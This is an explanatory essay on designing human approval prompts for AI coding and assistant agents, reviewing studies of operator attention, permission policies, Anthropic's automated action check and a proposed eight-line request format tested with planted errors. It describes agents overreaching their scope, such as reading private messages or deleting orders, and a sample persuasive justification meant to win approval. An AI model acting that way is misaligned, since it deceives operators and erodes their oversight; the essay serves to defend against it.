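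Zou and Borst also describe an earlier European project, ARTIMATION, in which controllers preferred to see only the solution and its instructions because they were short of time. The controllers thought explanations would help during training but should stay hidden in real operations unless someone asked for them. Both studies report preferences, which can differ from what helps people catch errors.

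The system could also choose how much detail to show. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built a decision aid that estimates operators' trust from whether they follow its advice and their workload from how quickly they answer. It then selects a low, medium or high level of detail. They report that this can improve the joint performance of person and machine. Agreement is an ambiguous signal on an approval screen, because an operator may say yes after checking the advice or without reading it.

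None of this research shows that a short display lets people catch as many errors as a full one. Until somebody tests that, a sensible rule is to show by default any fact that could change the operator's answer and that they wouldn't think to ask about. The rest can be a click away.

### Before or after the operator forms a judgement

An explanation shown with a proposal can influence operators before they have formed their own judgement. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested ways to prevent this with 199 online participants. They saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient 75% of the time.

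The ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think, participants had to decide before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
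| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped people resist wrong suggestions but didn't make them more accurate overall. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the suggestion was right, which cancelled out most of the gain. In cases where the AI was wrong, people using a forcing design still did much worse than people who had no AI.

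The designs also made users somewhat less satisfied. People rated them as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64). They were also slightly less keen to use the system often, though that difference could be due to chance. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, this rating fell reliably, from 3.75 to 3.44, although this group also benefited the most. Across all the designs, people did best on the AI's mistakes when using the ones they liked and trusted least. A designer who picks the approval screen that operators prefer could therefore pick the one that helps them catch the fewest errors.

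The experiment supports forcing designs in general more strongly than it supports deciding first, because the three designs didn't differ reliably from each other. Buçinca and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people made better decisions when they saw the recommendation only after making their own choice. In Kornowicz's later income experiment, however, showing evidence only on request had no clear benefit.

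Deciding before seeing the AI's proposal also suits some tasks better than others. A doctor can name a likely disease first, but a developer can't guess which command an agent is about to propose. The developer could still predict part of its effect, for example by typing how many records they expect a deletion to remove before they see the request. If they type 300 and the request covers 1,240, the mismatch is a warning that doesn't depend on the agent's explanation. Nobody seems to have tested this with coding agents.

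### Deciding before the agent starts work

Operators can also make some decisions before the agent acts, by setting rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three arrangements with 113 people from outside the software industry. Every participant supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant took 11 actions that its tasks required and 7 that went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

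One group approved every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
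| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules were the least protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Part of that gap arose because the "never" rules had already removed some requests, probably those of the most cautious people. This can't explain the whole result, since the rules group also blocked fewer actions in total.

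The difference from approving every action was statistically reliable, but Yan assigned some later recruits only to the rules group, so the groups were not fully randomised. Participants also supervised a fictional person's day rather than their own. Still, the result is a reason not to count rules as protection when most of them only require the system to ask.

### Four hundred quick looks or twenty long ones

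An operator with about 33 minutes a day for approvals can review 400 requests for 5 seconds each or 20 requests for 100 seconds each. The operator can't give every request 100 seconds, so the designer has to decide how to use that time.

Suppose that a 5-second look catches 10% of errors and a 100-second look catches 60%. If the 400 requests include four errors, quick looks at all of them catch 0.4 errors on average. Long looks at 20 requests chosen at random catch only 0.12, because most of the errors are among the other 380. But if a filter picks 20 requests that include three of the four errors, long looks catch 1.8. In general, a few long looks are better when

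share of errors among the selected requests × share caught by a long look > share caught by a quick look.

With these figures, the filter needs to find only one error in six to break even.

Figures from 2026 suggest that people already give most requests very little attention. Anthropic reported early in the year that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Many requests never reach a person. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of the 290 incident reports that Zhong and colleagues studied.

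Asking people to be careful is unlikely to change this. Only 47.7% of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully, and one interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." In Wu and colleagues' survey, 62% of developers were very or extremely worried about unsafe commands. Yet those who had heard of incidents with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review, even after adjusting for how much they used agents.

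Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The difference suggests that people will exercise judgement over a few large decisions even when they have stopped doing so over many small ones, though plans may also need changing more often, and rejecting one before work starts wastes little effort.

Showing people fewer requests does not necessarily improve their answers. In Yan's experiment, people who saw 10 requests spent about 12 seconds on each, and people who saw 18 spent about 8. The first group approved 46% of the overreaching actions and the second 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The descriptions were the same in both groups, so the people who spent longer on each request had no extra detail to read.

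### What selecting by irreversibility or scope misses

The obvious way to choose the 20 requests is to pick actions that nobody can undo or that go beyond the operator's instructions. Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code takes roughly this approach. Claude Code can read files and edit project files without a check, because developers can review and reverse the edits later. The check screens most other actions, such as shell commands and changes outside the project, and blocks those it classifies as dangerous or unauthorised.

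Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In the check, a quick first stage passes anything suspicious to a slower second one.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Interruptions per 400 harmless actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 34 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 1 or 2 |

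The system blocks actions instead of referring each one to a person, but the same filter could choose what an operator sees. The first stage alone would use up the half-hour budget at about a minute per request. Both stages together would leave the operator almost undisturbed but miss about one overreaching action in six. (With only 52 cases, the true rate could be quite different.)

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The command often shows whether an action can be undone, but whether the action is within scope depends on what the operator meant.

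A filter of this kind also misses mistakes that are within scope and reversible, such as the billing program that skips customers who joined on 29 February. It doesn't catch an agent reading private messages either, because reading leaves every file unchanged, but nobody can undo the disclosure if the agent passes the messages on. And a filter that judges actions one at a time can let through a series of harmless steps that do damage together. So operators still need to review a sample of the actions that the filter lets through.

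### A request to delete 1,240 customer records

Even a well-chosen approval request is useless if the operator can't judge it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* finds that most commercial approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, one of the least informative forms. Written plans and previews of changes contain much more information, but systems mostly use them for whole plans and file edits.

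In this invented example, a manager has told an agent, "Remove the duplicate customers that the 3 March import created." The agent wants to delete 1,240 records. A persuasive request might read:

> I've carefully reviewed your customer database and found 1,240 redundant records. Removing them will speed up searches, improve your reports and follow data-management best practice. Everything is ready. Shall I go ahead?

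The agent could attach the same paragraph to a list of 1,240 genuine customers. A more useful request would look like this.

| Line | Text of the request | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Remove duplicate customers created by the 3 March import. | Whether this is the right job |
| Exact means | Run one delete command on the live database, for every record that shares an email address with an older record. | Whether to allow this method, on this database |
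| Authorised scope | Your instruction covers duplicates from the 3 March import. 1,173 of these records came from it and 67 did not. | Whether to shorten the list |
| Assumptions | Two records with the same email address belong to the same customer. | Whether to accept the matching rule |
| Not checked | Whether relatives or colleagues share an address. Whether last night's backup works. | What to check before answering |
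| Expected result | The number of customers falls from 48,310 to 47,070. The command also deletes 212 orders attached to these records. | Whether the outcome is acceptable |
| How to undo it | Restore the 2 a.m. backup, which takes 40 minutes and loses today's changes. | How cautious to be, and whether to wait until evening |
| Alternatives | Delete only the 1,173. Merge each pair and keep the orders. Hide the records for 30 days first. | What to choose instead of yes or no |

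The manager would probably exclude the 67 records and merge the rest, since nobody asked the agent to delete orders. They could also test the matching rule by looking at 20 pairs chosen at random. If a share *e* of the pairs are really different people,

chance of finding at least one such pair = 1 − (1 − *e*)^20.

A check of 20 randomly chosen pairs has an 88% chance of including at least one wrong pair if one in ten is wrong, 64% if one in twenty is, and only 18% if one in a hundred is. The check could therefore easily miss twelve lost customers, which is a good reason to hide the records before deleting them.

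The source of each line matters as much as its wording. A separate program can count the records and orders, and the scope line should quote or closely follow the operator's instruction. Only the agent can list its assumptions, so the display should label that line as the agent's account. Anthropic withholds the agent's commentary from its check because a persuasive justification could lead the check to a wrong decision. Anthropic found that the check did worse on overreaching actions when its input included both the commentary and the results of the agent's tools.

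Salerno and colleagues' interviewees were more willing to grant permission when an action matched what they had asked for, so an agent that repeats the operator's request in the goal line may win approval for a command that does something else. Putting the goal next to the records outside its scope makes the mismatch easier to see.

The full request takes about half a minute to read, which is practical for 20 requests a day but too long for 400. A short version could read, "Deletes 1,240 customers and 212 orders from the live database. 67 customers are outside your instruction. Nobody has tested the backup." It includes the facts most likely to change the operator's answer, and the operator can click to see the rest.

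### Testing a format with planted errors

The eight lines are a reasonable design, but similar ideas have failed in experiments. For example, displays that listed requirements with ticks made people more confident when they missed an error. An organisation can test a format on its own operators before relying on it.

1. **Collect real requests.** Take them from the operators' ordinary work, and have somebody who knows that work confirm which are right.
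2. **Plant errors.** Change one important fact in some of the requests, such as the database, the scope or the goal. Make sure that approving a planted request runs nothing. Anthropic did this by changing only the text that testers saw.
3. **Use the same explanation style throughout.** Right and wrong requests need the same layout, length, tone and apparent confidence. Otherwise, operators may learn to spot clumsy writing instead of bad proposals. In some wrong requests, the agent's account should repeat the error, as it often would in real work.
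4. **Assign formats at random.** Let each operator use every format, but never show them the right and wrong versions of the same request.
5. **Keep errors rare.** Plant them in about one request in ten, some early in a session and some late, when attention has faded.
6. **Record the answer, time and confidence.** Ask people who refuse a request to name the fault, and count a correction as a caught error.

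The results should include false rejections as well as caught errors. Yan, for example, reported how often people allowed required actions, which was 94% of the time in the group that had to approve every action.

Suppose 45 operators each answer 40 requests, divided equally among three formats. Each format then has 540 right requests and 60 wrong ones. The results might look like this.

| | Raw command | Persuasive paragraph | Eight lines |
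|---|---|---|---|
| Error-catching rate | 12 of 60 (20%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| False-rejection rate | 11 of 540 (2%) | 5 of 540 (1%) | 27 of 540 (5%) |
| Correct decisions | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.5% |
| Average time per request | 6 seconds | 8 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 |

Operators are almost equally accurate overall with the three formats, but they catch five times as many errors with the eight lines as with the persuasive paragraph. The confidence figures also matter, because operators who feel sure after missing an error are unlikely to look again. Their confidence after missing an error should be compared with their confidence after catching one, because a format that makes them doubt every answer doesn't help them decide what to recheck.

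Across 600 requests, operators catch 18 more errors with the eight lines than with the raw command, but they take 4 hours and 50 minutes longer. Each extra error caught takes about 16 minutes and comes with roughly one needless refusal. If a filter could pick out a fifth of the requests containing four-fifths of the errors, and operators saw the eight lines only for those, the added time would fall to about 4 minutes per extra error caught.

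People may read a new format carefully at first but skim it once it becomes familiar. The organisation should repeat the test with new planted errors after a month of normal use, before relying on the first result.
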